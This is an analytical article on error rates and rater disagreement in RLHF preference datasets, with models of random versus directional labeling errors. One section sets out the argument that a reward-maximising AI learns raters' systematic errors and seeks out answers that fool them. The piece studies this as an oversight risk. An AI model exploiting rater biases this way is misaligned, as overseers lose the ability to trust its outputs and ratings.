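A model rarely gets an obvious pair wrong, so its false alarms are concentrated among close or subjective pairs. Of the pairs on which human annotators often disagreed, Yeh and colleagues attributed only 2% to plain mislabeling. Reversing the flagged labels on such pairs mostly replaces a person's preference with the model's.

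In Song and colleagues' results, the flagging method evidently selected labels that models tend to contradict, only some of which were errors. Three chat models contradicted 73% to 83% of the test labels that Gemini had confirmed as wrong, but they also contradicted 53% to 61% of the flagged labels that Gemini had cleared, compared with 35% to 39% of labels in the whole test split. The first range is therefore weaker support for Gemini's judgments than it appears on its own.

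Flagging only the most extreme pairs finds more errors per pair checked. Gemini confirmed 53 errors among the 100 most extreme test pairs, but about 43 per 100 among all 450, including errors in the neighbors. In Wang and colleagues' data, the lowest-scoring pairs were also far more suspect than those scoring near zero.

### The HH-RLHF estimates side by side

Estimates for HH-RLHF now range from 9% to 44%:

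| Source | Who or what judged | Sample | What counts against a label | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | Three annotators, by majority | 160 pairs, weighted to match the dataset | Rejected answer is better; "both good" and "both bad" allowed | 9–18% |
| Song and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,490 random training labels | Label is objectively wrong; toss-ups don't count | 15% |
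| Song and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Random test labels | Same | 18% |
| Wang and colleagues | Ten reward models | Training set | Average score favors the rejected answer | 25% |
| Xu and colleagues | One reward model | Training set | Score favors the rejected answer | 25% |
| Yeh and colleagues | Eight reward models | Whole dataset | At most three agree with the label | 26% |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4 | 76,256 training pairs | Picks the rejected answer at least three times in four | 27% |
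| Song and colleagues | Three chat models, separately | 8,548 test pairs | Picks the rejected answer | 35–39% |
| Bai and colleagues | Anthropic researchers | About 320 comparisons | Researcher and crowdworker disagree | 37% |
| Pan and colleagues | Confident learning | 321,600 single answers | Opposite label reaches its threshold | 39% |
| Chehbouni and colleagues | The paper's authors | About 4,200 chosen answers in the harmless part | Chosen answer is harmful | 44% |

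The last two rows are based on judgments of single answers, so they don't measure how often the label favored the wrong answer. The other estimates differ mainly in whether the judge had to choose between the answers. Judges who could call a pair a tie or reject both answers contradicted 9% to 18% of labels, while those who had to choose on nearly every pair contradicted 25% to 39%.

Close calls can explain much of this gap. As with Anthropic's own check, forcing a choice on them could add about 10 points, raising 15% to 25%. The judge's mistakes on the remaining pairs add more.

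Among the judges that had to choose, the reward models gave lower figures partly because they had trained on some or all of the labels they were checking. A model that Song and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF scored the rejected answer higher in 32% of *test* pairs, which it had not seen in training. Wang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both found 25%, but this match is weak confirmation because Xu and colleagues followed Wang and colleagues' method on the same data.

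Gemini judged 15% to 18% of random labels wrong, and the human majority judged 9% to 18% wrong. This is the most informative comparison because the judges were very different and both could decline to pick a winner. But neither study used experts matched to the subject of each prompt. Gemini also saw the original labels, and the human annotators may have seen them too. Both figures could therefore be missing errors that only a specialist would notice.

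## Disagreement that is not error

Specialists relabeling HH-RLHF would probably catch false statements that Gemini and the human annotators missed. Specialists would also overrule some labels when their own choice is no more correct than the original, for example on a MultiPref prompt that asks for a refried bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem.

The main objection to treating experts as ground truth is that people can want different things without any of them being mistaken. Expertise is knowledge of facts and consequences, but a preference also depends on what someone wants. *Label from Somewhere* (2026) criticizes settling disagreements by majority vote or by deferring to an "expert" adjudicator, because a single label suppresses legitimate differences in perspective. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) introduced the term "human label variation"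 for such differences and argues against discarding them.

Experts don't share one standard either. MultiPref's two experts agreed with each other on only half the pairs. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026), a study of experts evaluating business proposals, concludes that experts can apply different but reasonable standards.

The objection is weaker for questions that only look like matters of taste. Another MultiPref user asked for an explanation of "Schrödinger's cat" after overhearing the term. One answer uses the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, and the other discusses only the absurdity of the idea. Which answer beginners tend to follow is a question of fact, and a teacher who has explained the thought experiment to hundreds of them knows the answer. A physicist who has never taught beginners may not know it, even though she has the more relevant degree.

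Low agreement is also weak evidence of careless labeling. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) recruited four committed computer science students to judge answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students had unlimited time, could ask the researchers for clarification, and rated specific qualities such as reasoning and organization. Their agreement (Fleiss's kappa) still ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, depending on the quality and the models.

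### What raters disagree about

Zhang and colleagues studied why raters disagree by examining pairs with split labels in MultiPref, which has four raters per pair, and in an unfiltered version of HelpSteer2, which has three to five. HelpSteer2's raters scored each answer separately, so they treated a one-point gap between a rater's two scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a strong one. They counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had more than a slight preference.

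By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one rater who strongly preferred it. Weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was low in both datasets, at 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

The 39% doesn't by itself show that people want different things, because with four raters a single mistake can split a pair. If every pair had a right answer and each rater independently missed it 12% of the time, about 40% of pairs would have a split. The better evidence is what Zhang and colleagues found when they read samples of the diverging pairs and assigned causes:

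| Cause | Example of what the answers do | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear prompt | Told to pretend to be a database server, one describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length | Spend 356 words or 53 on whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Compare two styles of hot pot in a numbered list or under headings | 20% | 32% |
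| Aesthetic taste | Give the bean recipe in two different nonsense poems | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Explain Schrödinger's cat with or without the Copenhagen interpretation | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Reject physical discipline for pets or suggest "acceptable" kinds | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Decline a garbled arithmetic question or guess what it means | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Help with a video game about overthrowing the US government or refuse | 5% | 4% |
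| Two kinds of refusal | Push back in different ways on a loaded question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Contain false statements or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Disagreement over a pair can have several causes, so each column adds up to about 160%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt influenced over 75% of the disagreements, and that most disagreements reflect individual tastes rather than mistakes by raters. Yeh and colleagues' reading of HH-RLHF suggests the same.

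Errors in the answers are still a factor in 14% of MultiPref's diverging pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, or between 5% and 6% of all pairs in each dataset. These shares don't measure how many labels are wrong, because two raters may both notice a false statement but differ over how much it matters, and a false statement that every rater misses produces no disagreement.

The percentages are also rough. They come from samples of 50 to 100 pairs per dataset, so the figures for errors have margins of about 7 to 12 points. Three of the paper's authors coded pairs independently to test the categories and reached a kappa of just under 0.6. It is easier to see how two answers differ than why a rater chose one. A coder who sees a long answer next to a short one may attribute the disagreement to length, when one rater actually stopped reading halfway and missed a mistake near the end. The 75% is therefore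 best read as the share of disagreements that taste or ambiguity *could* explain.

Standard reward models don't learn which pairs people disagree on. Zhang and colleagues found that these models preferred one answer about as strongly in diverging pairs as in pairs with high agreement, even when trained on every rater's label instead of the majority's. Models that predict a range of scores for each answer were better at identifying diverging pairs. They were 16 percentage points more likely to rank a random diverging pair as more divisive than a random agreed one. Replacing the crowd's label with an expert's would not help, because the reward model would still learn that one side's taste is correct.

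### Labels with no stable preference behind them

Zhang and colleagues' explanation assumes that raters who disagree want different things. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many raters have no stable preference. They draw on research going back to 1964, when Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, often gave almost unrelated answers. Survey researchers call these answers non-attitudes. People also form preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so a different wording can change their choice.

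Ghafouri and colleagues first looked for raters in PRISM who had scored nearly identical material twice, and counted a gap of at least 15 points out of 100 as inconsistent. They found 136 inconsistent cases out of 683, or 20%. But in 70 of the 136, the prompt was the same but the answers differed, so the rater may have had a good reason to score them differently. Only 44 cases involved exactly the same prompt, answer and model, and their average gap was 35 points.

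The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes. For example, one rater scored a friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified another 14 as constructed preferences. In one of these, a rater gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and could have seen it as balanced one time and evasive the next. Most of the rest looked like inattention, such as a score of 47 for an answer that only repeated the question.

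These proportions describe only cases that were already inconsistent, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM. Scores for single answers can also be less stable than choices between answers. A rater who gives a greeting 10 points one day and 100 the next may still prefer it to a rude reply both times.

In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts are. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. In four other pairs, one prompt was meant to be clearly worse, but in 7.9% of cases the rater scored the other prompt more than 15 points higher. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which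 were worse.

The paper's most striking result is that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. PluriHarms has few near-duplicates, so this analysis uses a different measure of inconsistency. For rater *a* and a theme *t*, such as privacy, it is:

$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s scores on theme } t}{\text{expected variance of as many of } a\text{'s scores, drawn at random}}$$

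A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores on privacy vary about as much as her scores in general. The researchers split the raters at the median ratio, repeatedly drew panels of five, and checked whether most of each panel scored a prompt above 50.

According to the appendix, panels of consistent raters flipped the verdict on 17 prompts, and panels of inconsistent raters flipped it on 11. If the analysis covered all 150 PluriHarms prompts, the 18.6% figure roughly matches the two counts combined, and removing the inconsistent raters flipped only about 11% of the verdicts. Some of those flips could also be chance, since any random half of the raters would change a few close verdicts.

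The measure is also questionable because prompts about privacy differ in how harmful they are. A rater who gives a harmless prompt 5 points and a dangerous one 95 is right to distinguish them, but she gets a high inconsistency ratio for it. Ghafouri and colleagues have good evidence that some labels reflect no stable view, but not of how many. They also leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

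### Asking the same rater again

Having the same person judge a pair twice, as Liu and colleagues propose, is the cleanest way to find unstable labels. An expert and a crowdworker may disagree because they differ in knowledge, taste or how they read the instructions, or because one of them wavered. If a rater contradicts herself a few days later, wavering is the most likely explanation, since her knowledge and taste have probably hardly changed.

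*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of how often people repeat their own preferences. Ten people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called an answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

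If each person has a usual choice for every pair and departs from it at random, a repeat rate of 68% means they depart from it 20% of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. An expert who knew everyone's usual choice would still contradict a fifth of the labels, even if no rater had missed any facts. The 68% has a margin of error of at least ±11 points. It may also be too low, because raters who called the pair a tie the second time apparently counted as having changed their minds.

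Experts also disagree with themselves, but less on faults they can check. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), an Italian and a German annotator marked faults in narration that describes videos for blind viewers, and later repeated some of the work. Kappa between each annotator's first and second labels was 0.56 to 0.72 for bad grammar, but 0.29 for poor descriptions of characters and 0.04 for missing context. Their overall quality ratings were more consistent, at 0.72 and 0.80, than their labels for some of the faults behind those ratings.

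Having raters label the same items twice can't reveal every problem. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can be perfectly consistent while answering different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. Repeating 5% would add only $250 to a $5,000 project.

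### Standards that rise over time

A reviewer who reads two answers from 2022 in 2026 has seen much better ones since, so she may reject an answer that seemed fine at the time, even though neither she nor the original rater has made a mistake.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) measured this effect in 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. The study used only pairs of models with fixed versions, and voters didn't know which models they were judging. For the same two models, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had enough votes in both years for a direct comparison, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

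A change in who was voting doesn't explain this, because the same voters (identified by network address) also became harsher, by 1.90 points a month. Harder prompts could explain part of it. Controlling for language, subject and difficulty lowered the rise only slightly, to about 1.6 points, but the data contain no prompt texts, so the researchers couldn't compare votes on identical prompts.

Choices *between* answers were much more stable. Among the 2024 votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend, with a margin of about ±0.25 points a month. It had fallen during 2023, when there were far fewer votes.

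Old labels that say only which answer is better should therefore still hold on average, although some individual choices may have changed in opposite directions and canceled out. Ratings of single answers and verdicts that both answers are bad are less likely to hold. Reviewers today would probably find more bad pairs in HH-RLHF than reviewers in 2022 would have, and give HelpSteer's answers lower scores than the original raters did. It is unclear how much lower. The data stop in August 2024, and "both are bad" votes can't keep rising at 1.71 points a month, which would add 82 points in four years.

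Chen and colleagues couldn't determine whether voters were demanding more or looking more closely. This matters for counting errors because the first rater made a mistake if she overlooked a false statement that a reviewer later spotted, but not if the reviewer disagrees only because she now expects more detail.

A relabeling study can correct for rising standards by including reference answers that people rated in both periods. Chen and colleagues tried something similar with 18 models. They estimated the monthly drift from votes on other models and subtracted it, which reduced the average rise from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

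### Which disagreements to count as errors

An expert's disagreement is a reason to look at a label again. It is fair to call the label an error if it meets at least one of three conditions:

1. **A checkable fact overturns it.** The fact must be important enough to change which answer is better. The expert has to point to evidence that others can check, since her opinion alone isn't enough. A wrong date in an otherwise much better answer doesn't make the label wrong.
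2. **It breaches the instructions.** The rule must be one that the rater actually received, in the version that applied at the time. A reviewer's own rule, or one from a later project, doesn't count.
3. **The original rater would take it back.** This covers misclicks, misreadings and anything else that she would herself call a mistake.

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) applied the third condition to a different task, deciding whether one statement follows from another. Four annotators labeled 500 items and gave a reason for each label. At least a month later, they read all the reasons, including their own, with the names removed, and marked which ones made sense. A label counted as an error if everyone who had given it rejected their own reason.

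The annotators stood by 89% of their reasons, and the procedure removed 129 of 878 labels, or 15%. Agreement, measured by a statistic similar to kappa, rose from 0.35 to 0.50. Much of the disagreement therefore remained after the annotators withdrew the labels they no longer stood by.

Showing raters their old labels and asking whether they stand by them is unreliable. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between AI answers and then justify their choices. In 200 cases, the justification page secretly presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They noticed only 9% of these swaps, and some praised details found only in the rejected answer. Poor memory may partly explain this, since they saw only one answer when justifying their choice. An auditor should still have raters judge the pair afresh before showing them the old label.

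When a rater chooses differently the second time, the first choice counts as an error only if she also says that it was a mistake and explains what she had missed. Otherwise, it may have been a close call on which she was equally happy with either response.

Any other disagreement should stay in the data as disagreement, ideally with the number of raters on each side. Some training methods can use this information. The method in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) filters out logically inconsistent labels and keeps cases where annotators agree on which answer is better but disagree about how bad the other one is.

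Auditors should report a separate count for each condition, because a label can meet one and not another, as in the honey example. For most public datasets, they can't check the third condition because nobody can ask the original raters. They can count only factual mistakes and breaches of instructions, and will miss slips that only the rater could have recognized.

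## Telling random noise from errors with a consistent direction

Two datasets with the same share of wrong labels can produce very different chat models if the mistakes are random in one and consistently favor one kind of answer in the other. The overall error rate doesn't show this difference, but a researcher with expert labels for a random sample can check whether the mistakes favor one kind of answer.

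### Random flips

Let p be the chance that an attentive rater prefers answer A to answer B, and suppose that a slip reverses the recorded choice with probability r, whatever the answers contain. The chance that the dataset records A as the winner is then:

$$p' = (1-r)\,p + r\,(1-p) = r + (1-2r)\,p$$

If raters flip their labels at random 20% of the time, a 90% preference for A becomes 74%, and a 60% preference becomes 56%. In general, if p is the true preference for A, r is the flip rate and p′ is the recorded preference, then p′ − ½ = (1 − 2r)(p − ½). As long as r is below 50%, flips move preferences toward 50% but never past it, so the better answer still wins more often.

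If 20% of labels are flipped, each measured preference is only 0.6 times as far from 50% as it should be, so measuring a nearly even preference equally well takes about 1/0.6² ≈ 2.8 times as many labels. Flips also hide how strong a preference is, because at this rate none can look stronger than 80%, even if every attentive rater would reject the answer that recommends honey.

The Bradley-Terry model already allows for some inconsistency between raters. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the model from three assumptions. Every answer has a true score, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between the biases for two answers follows the same logistic distribution for every pair. Under the third assumption, the biases don't favor any type of answer, so directional errors violate it. Random flips add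 error beyond these biases.

### Errors that favor a feature

A simple way to model a directional error is to add a term to the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which in the Bradley-Terry model equals the difference between the two answers' scores:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + b\,\big(f(A)-f(B)\big)$$

Here f is a feature such as length, and b is how strongly raters favor it beyond what it is worth. Suppose 60% of attentive raters would prefer the shorter of two answers, which is a log-odds of 0.41. If the extra term is 0.8 toward the longer answer, the log-odds fall to −0.39, and only about 40% of labels favor the shorter one, so the majority label is wrong. A 90% preference for the shorter answer would fall only to 80%. An extra term of this size reverses every preference for the shorter answer that is weaker than 69% and doesn't reverse stronger ones.

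More data helps with random flips but makes the effect of the length bias more certain. The table shows how often a majority of independent labels favors the shorter answer when the true preference for it is 60%:

| Number of labels | No errors | 20% random flips | Push of 0.8 toward the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 56% | 40% |
| 101 | 98% | 89% | 2% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

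The added term is b times the difference in length between the two answers, so a reward model can fit the biased labels perfectly by giving each answer its true score plus b times its length. High accuracy on new labels from the same raters is therefore no evidence against a directional error.

*ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) derives a general formula for the error in a training step that combines trusted and biased labels. The paper's biased labels come from an AI, but the same algebra applies to labels from people. If all N labels come from the biased source, the expected squared error is B² + σ²/N, where B is the bias and σ² is the variance between individual labels. Adding labels shrinks only σ²/N. In the length example, the estimate misses the true 60% by about 20 points, however many biased labels are collected. An estimate from seven unbiased labels would have a lower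 expected squared error than one from a million biased labels.

Small biases are harder to notice. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that raters who work under sustained distress may start to favor answers that immediately validate feelings. Most public evidence of such distress comes from content moderation, not preference labeling. In one of their illustrations, the distress shifts preferences by 15 points in a fifth of the labels, which moves the overall preference by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%. The difference between the two answers' scores then changes by only 0.12, but training a chat model on the scores multiplies the odds of the favored answer by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

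Errors can have a consistent direction without being correlated between raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. This correlation makes the average preference less certain but doesn't shift it. The 3-point shift would remain even if every rater worked independently.

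### Mistakes on hard pairs

Annotators can also make more mistakes on some pairs than on others without favoring a side. Sun and colleagues assume that an annotator's chance of picking the better answer rises from 50% toward 100% as the gap between the true scores grows. In one version, the chance is σ(βΔ), where Δ is the gap and β is the annotator's skill. With β = 1, an annotator is right 55% of the time when the gap is 0.2 and 88% of the time when it is 2.

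The error rate then depends on the answers as much as on the annotator. If the scores of answers to a prompt follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, an annotator with β = 1 labels 67.5% of pairs correctly. If the standard deviation is 2, the same annotator labels 77.8% correctly. A dataset of very similar answers can therefore have an error rate of about a third even if no annotator was careless or biased.

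The better answer always keeps more than half of the votes, so enough labels can still reveal the right order. Sun and colleagues prove that a model that matches the noisy labels closely enough will usually rank answers correctly. But their bound applies only if the model agrees with more than 85% of the labels. The reward model that Song and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF agreed with about 68% of the dataset's test labels.

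*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) also analyzes random flips and uncertainty that depends on the gap between scores. Neither kind of noise favors one type of answer, so guarantees based on them don't cover raters who prefer longer answers just because they are longer.

### The same error rate in two different datasets

In an invented study, experts relabel 1,000 randomly chosen pairs, each with a longer and a shorter answer. They prefer the longer answer in 600 pairs and the shorter one in 400, and they overturn 200 of the original labels. Here are two ways this could happen:

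| | Overturned where experts prefer the longer answer | Overturned where experts prefer the shorter answer | Total overturned | Original labels favoring the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 120 of 600 (20%) | 80 of 400 (20%) | 200 | 560 |
| Raters favor length | 40 of 600 (7%) | 160 of 400 (40%) | 200 | 720 |

Both datasets have an error rate of 20%. With random errors, the longer answer wins 56% of the original comparisons, slightly less than the experts' 60%, because random flips move every win rate toward 50%. With the length bias, the longer answer wins 72%.

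### Comparing error rates by feature

The simplest test for direction, shown in the table, is to group the pairs by which answer the experts prefer and compare the error rates. The researcher needs a random sample, experts who haven't seen the original labels, and features chosen in advance. If she tries twenty features, one will probably appear to matter by chance. With 600 and 400 pairs, the margin of error for the gap between the two rates is about ±5 points, so chance can't explain a gap of 33 points. With 100 pairs in total, the margin would be about ±16 points.

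Grouping the pairs by the *original* label gives the wrong result. In the dataset with random errors, 80 of the 560 labels for the longer answer are wrong (14%), compared with 120 of the 440 labels for the shorter answer (27%). The raters seem to favor short answers, although their error rate was the same whichever answer was better. Counting overturned labels is misleading in the same way, since 120 of the 200 mistakes went against the longer answer only because it was better more often.

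Differences in difficulty can also look like a bias. Suppose raters err on 30% of close pairs and 10% of clear ones, regardless of which answer is longer. If 80% of the pairs where the shorter answer is better are close, but only 30% of the others are, raters will err on 26% of the first group and 16% of the second, as if they favored longer answers. To check for this, the researcher can ask the experts how strong each preference is and compare error rates among pairs of similar difficulty.

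The experts' own random mistakes matter less but can still produce a gap. If the experts in the random-error example were wrong on 10% of pairs, they would appear to overturn 24% of labels where they prefer the longer answer and 29% where they prefer the shorter one. A gap of a few points is therefore weak evidence of bias, even in a large sample.

### Regressing the labels on several features

Longer answers often contain more lists, more detail and more caveats, so a gap in error rates by length doesn't show that raters were responding to length. A logistic regression can estimate the effect of several features at once. The version with just one feature is:

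$$\log\text{-odds}(\text{original label favors the longer answer}) = \alpha z + b$$

Here z is 1 if the experts prefer the longer answer and −1 if they prefer the shorter one. The coefficient α measures how closely the original labels follow the experts, and b measures how much the labels favor the longer answer regardless of which one the experts prefer. In the invented study, random errors give α = 1.39 and b = 0, while the length bias gives α = 1.52 and b = 1.12. The researcher can test more features by adding a term for each one, such as the difference in the number of lists.

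These differences need to keep their signs. With only the absolute difference in length, the researcher can find out whether raters make more mistakes when answers differ a lot in length, but not whether they favor the longer or the shorter one. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) deliberately use features of this kind in *When Human Preferences Flip*. Their method predicts a flip rate for each pair from the two answers' average length, the absolute difference in length, and similar measures of how predictable the text is and how the model scores it. Swapping the two answers changes none of these features, so the method can detect that some pairs are harder, but not that raters favor the longer answer.

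Besides enough pairs, a regression needs enough overturned labels. A common rule of thumb is at least ten per feature. The features must also vary separately across pairs. If nearly every long answer contains a list, no sample size will reliably show whether the raters liked length or lists. And if the researcher leaves out a feature that raters care about, such as a confident tone, the regression can attribute its effect to length.

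Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also propose testing whether raters' circumstances affect their labels, for example whether preferences drift during a session or after a run of distressing prompts. This requires timestamps and, ideally, an identifier for each rater. Their hypothesis would lose support if the labels stayed stable after accounting for the prompt's topic, the model version and changes to the instructions.

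### Checking whether majority votes improve

If raters make independent mistakes at the same rate e on every pair, the majority vote of three raters is wrong with probability e²(3 − 2e), because at least two of the three must err. When a single rater is wrong 25% of the time, the majority is wrong 16% of the time with three raters and 10% with five. If adding raters reduces the error rate in a real dataset by much less than this, some pairs must be harder than others or raters must share some mistakes.

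The next table compares three invented datasets in which a single rater is wrong 25% of the time overall. In the second, raters mislabel 5% of the easy half of the pairs and 45% of the hard half. In the third, the error rate is 10% on 70% of the pairs, but a misleading feature raises it to 60% on the other 30%.

| Raters in the vote | Equal difficulty | Easy and hard pairs | Misleading feature |
|---|---|---|---|
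| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 16% | 22% | 21% |
| 5 | 10% | 20% | 21% |
| 101 | under 0.1% | 8% | 29% |

With up to five raters, hard pairs and a misleading feature produce almost the same voting results. Telling them apart by voting takes far more raters, such as 101 per pair, and nobody collects that many labels. If voting with three and five raters helps less than expected, the mistakes aren't uniform and independent, but the researcher has to compare error rates by feature to find out whether they have a consistent direction.

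The test needs reference labels and at least five separately recorded labels per pair, and even MultiPref has only four. Mistakes in the reference labels also make the improvement look slower. If the expert is randomly wrong on 10% of pairs, the expected sequence changes from 25%, 16% and 10% to 30%, 23% and 18%.

### When the experts share the bias

All of these tests fail if the experts make the same directional mistake as the original raters. In the invented dataset with random errors, both groups of pairs have a measured error rate of 20%. Suppose that in 100 of the 600 pairs where the experts chose the longer answer, the shorter one was better, but length misled the experts too. If the original raters agreed with the experts on 80 of those 100 pairs, the true error rates are 32% when the shorter answer is better and 20% when the longer one is. The researcher would still see 20% in both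 groups and conclude that the errors were random.

A majority vote can be even more misleading. If the experts are wrong on exactly the pairs that most raters get wrong, the apparent error rate falls toward zero as more raters vote, even though the vote becomes more reliably wrong on those pairs.

To detect a bias that the experts share, the researcher needs evidence that doesn't rely on their overall impression. For factual questions, she can check the answers against a reliable source. To test for a bias toward a feature like length, she can pad an answer with repetition and show the original and padded versions to different experts, each against the same rival answer. If the padded version wins more often, the experts favor length for its own sake. The experiment works only if the padding adds nothing useful, and it can't reveal a bias that nobody has thought to test for.

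### The dispute over regular errors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that human feedback is dangerous because its errors have a pattern. In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, he describes raters' mistakes as "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best prediction of what a rater will say includes the mistakes. A system that learns from ratings learns to expect higher scores in the cases that fool people, and a powerful system that maximizes those scores will seek out those cases. Yudkowsky expects a system that learned and maximized the ratings perfectly to kill its operators.

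The formula for directional errors supports the first part of this argument, since the reward model that best fits biased labels includes the bias. Optimization can also make a moderate bias worse. In the length example, the added term reversed true preferences of up to 69%. If a chat model learns to write answers that differ twice as much in length, and the bias grows in proportion, the term reverses preferences of up to 83%, or up to 92% at three times the difference. The penalty for drifting from the starting model limits this, but doesn't remove the incentive to exploit the bias.

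The main counterargument is that neural networks cope well with bad labels. In Zack M. Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, the character Simplicia notes that networks can learn to recognize handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one. The correct digit only has to be slightly more common than the most common wrong one. She asks why biased human ratings should do more than slightly reduce performance, though she concedes that the two results may apply to different kinds of systems.

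Her example applies only under that condition. If the twenty noisy labels are spread evenly over ten digits, each digit gets two, and the one correct label gives the right digit three. With only two options, each would get ten noisy labels, and the better answer would lead by 11 to 10. That is a flip rate of 48%, which a network can overcome with enough data. But a directional error can put the wrong answer in the lead, as in the pair where the shorter answer falls from 60% to 40%, and the network then learns the wrong answer just as reliably. The digit results are good evidence that random flips average out, but not that directional errors do.

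The remaining hope is to find and correct the directional errors. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (August 2022), one researcher mostly agreed with Yudkowsky's claim about raters but hoped for an oversight process that was smarter than the model and whose errors the model couldn't easily exploit. Another agreed with the claim but was unsure whether people could build in enough self-correction for the most important parts of the feedback.

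Frankel and colleagues show how such a correction can work on a small scale. Their method compares biased and trusted labels on the same examples and relies more on the trusted labels as the estimated bias grows. But the method treats the trusted labels as correct, and they come from people, so it doesn't correct mistakes those people share with the biased source.

Correction seems feasible for ordinary preference data. A checker who doesn't share the crowd's taste for length can measure it, and many of the mistakes in HH-RLHF were obvious to a second reader. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger for mistakes that even the best available experts make, because nobody can supply trusted labels for them. Such mistakes will probably become more common as models write answers that fewer people can check.

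## Directional errors found in preference data

If raters choose the longer answer in 60% of pairs, they may be overrating length, or the longer answer may be better 60% of the time. The labels alone don't distinguish these cases. A preference for one kind of answer counts as an error only if a reference label or a checkable fact contradicts it. Most studies lack such a reference and report only what raters tend to choose.

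### Planted mistakes

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) provides the cleanest test because the researchers knew which answers were wrong, having planted the errors themselves. They had GPT-4 write several versions of answers to 40 general-knowledge questions: correct, with one minor factual error, with about three minor or three major ones, or with correct facts but bad spelling or grammar. The answers came in 12 types, half about 100 words long and half about 50. The researchers edited answers by hand when GPT-4 left out the intended mistakes.

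For a question about how to deal with stress, the answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

Pairing every type with every other, in both orders, gave 5,280 comparisons, and 377 crowdworkers judged them. The experts were 20 people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries, who judged a sample of 200. Wu and Aji turned the verdicts into Elo ratings, as in chess. A lead of d points implies an expected score, counting a tie as half a win, of:

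$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

Applying this formula to the published ratings gives:

| Expected score of | Against | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long correct answer | Long answer with major errors | 59% | 83% |
| Short correct answer | Short answer with major errors | 55% | 76% |
| Long correct answer | Short correct answer | 67% | 68% |
| Short correct answer | Long answer with major errors | 42% | 69% |

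Careless clicking could explain the crowdworkers' first two scores but not the 42%, because it wouldn't push a score below 50%. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, since each type appeared in 880 of the crowd's comparisons.

When both answers were correct, crowdworkers and experts favored the longer one about equally. The crowd's mistake therefore seems to come from giving major errors so little weight that an ordinary preference for more detail outweighed them. The experts' ratings are much less precise than the crowd's because each type of answer appeared in only about 33 expert comparisons, so a 100-point gap between two of those ratings could be chance.

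Wu and Aji then asked crowdworkers and experts to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. Even when judging accuracy alone, the crowdworkers evidently didn't check facts. Their Elo ratings were 963 for short correct answers and 955 for short answers with several major errors, which implies an expected score of 51% for the correct answers. The experts' ratings were 1040 and 787, which implies 81%.

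### Confident wording

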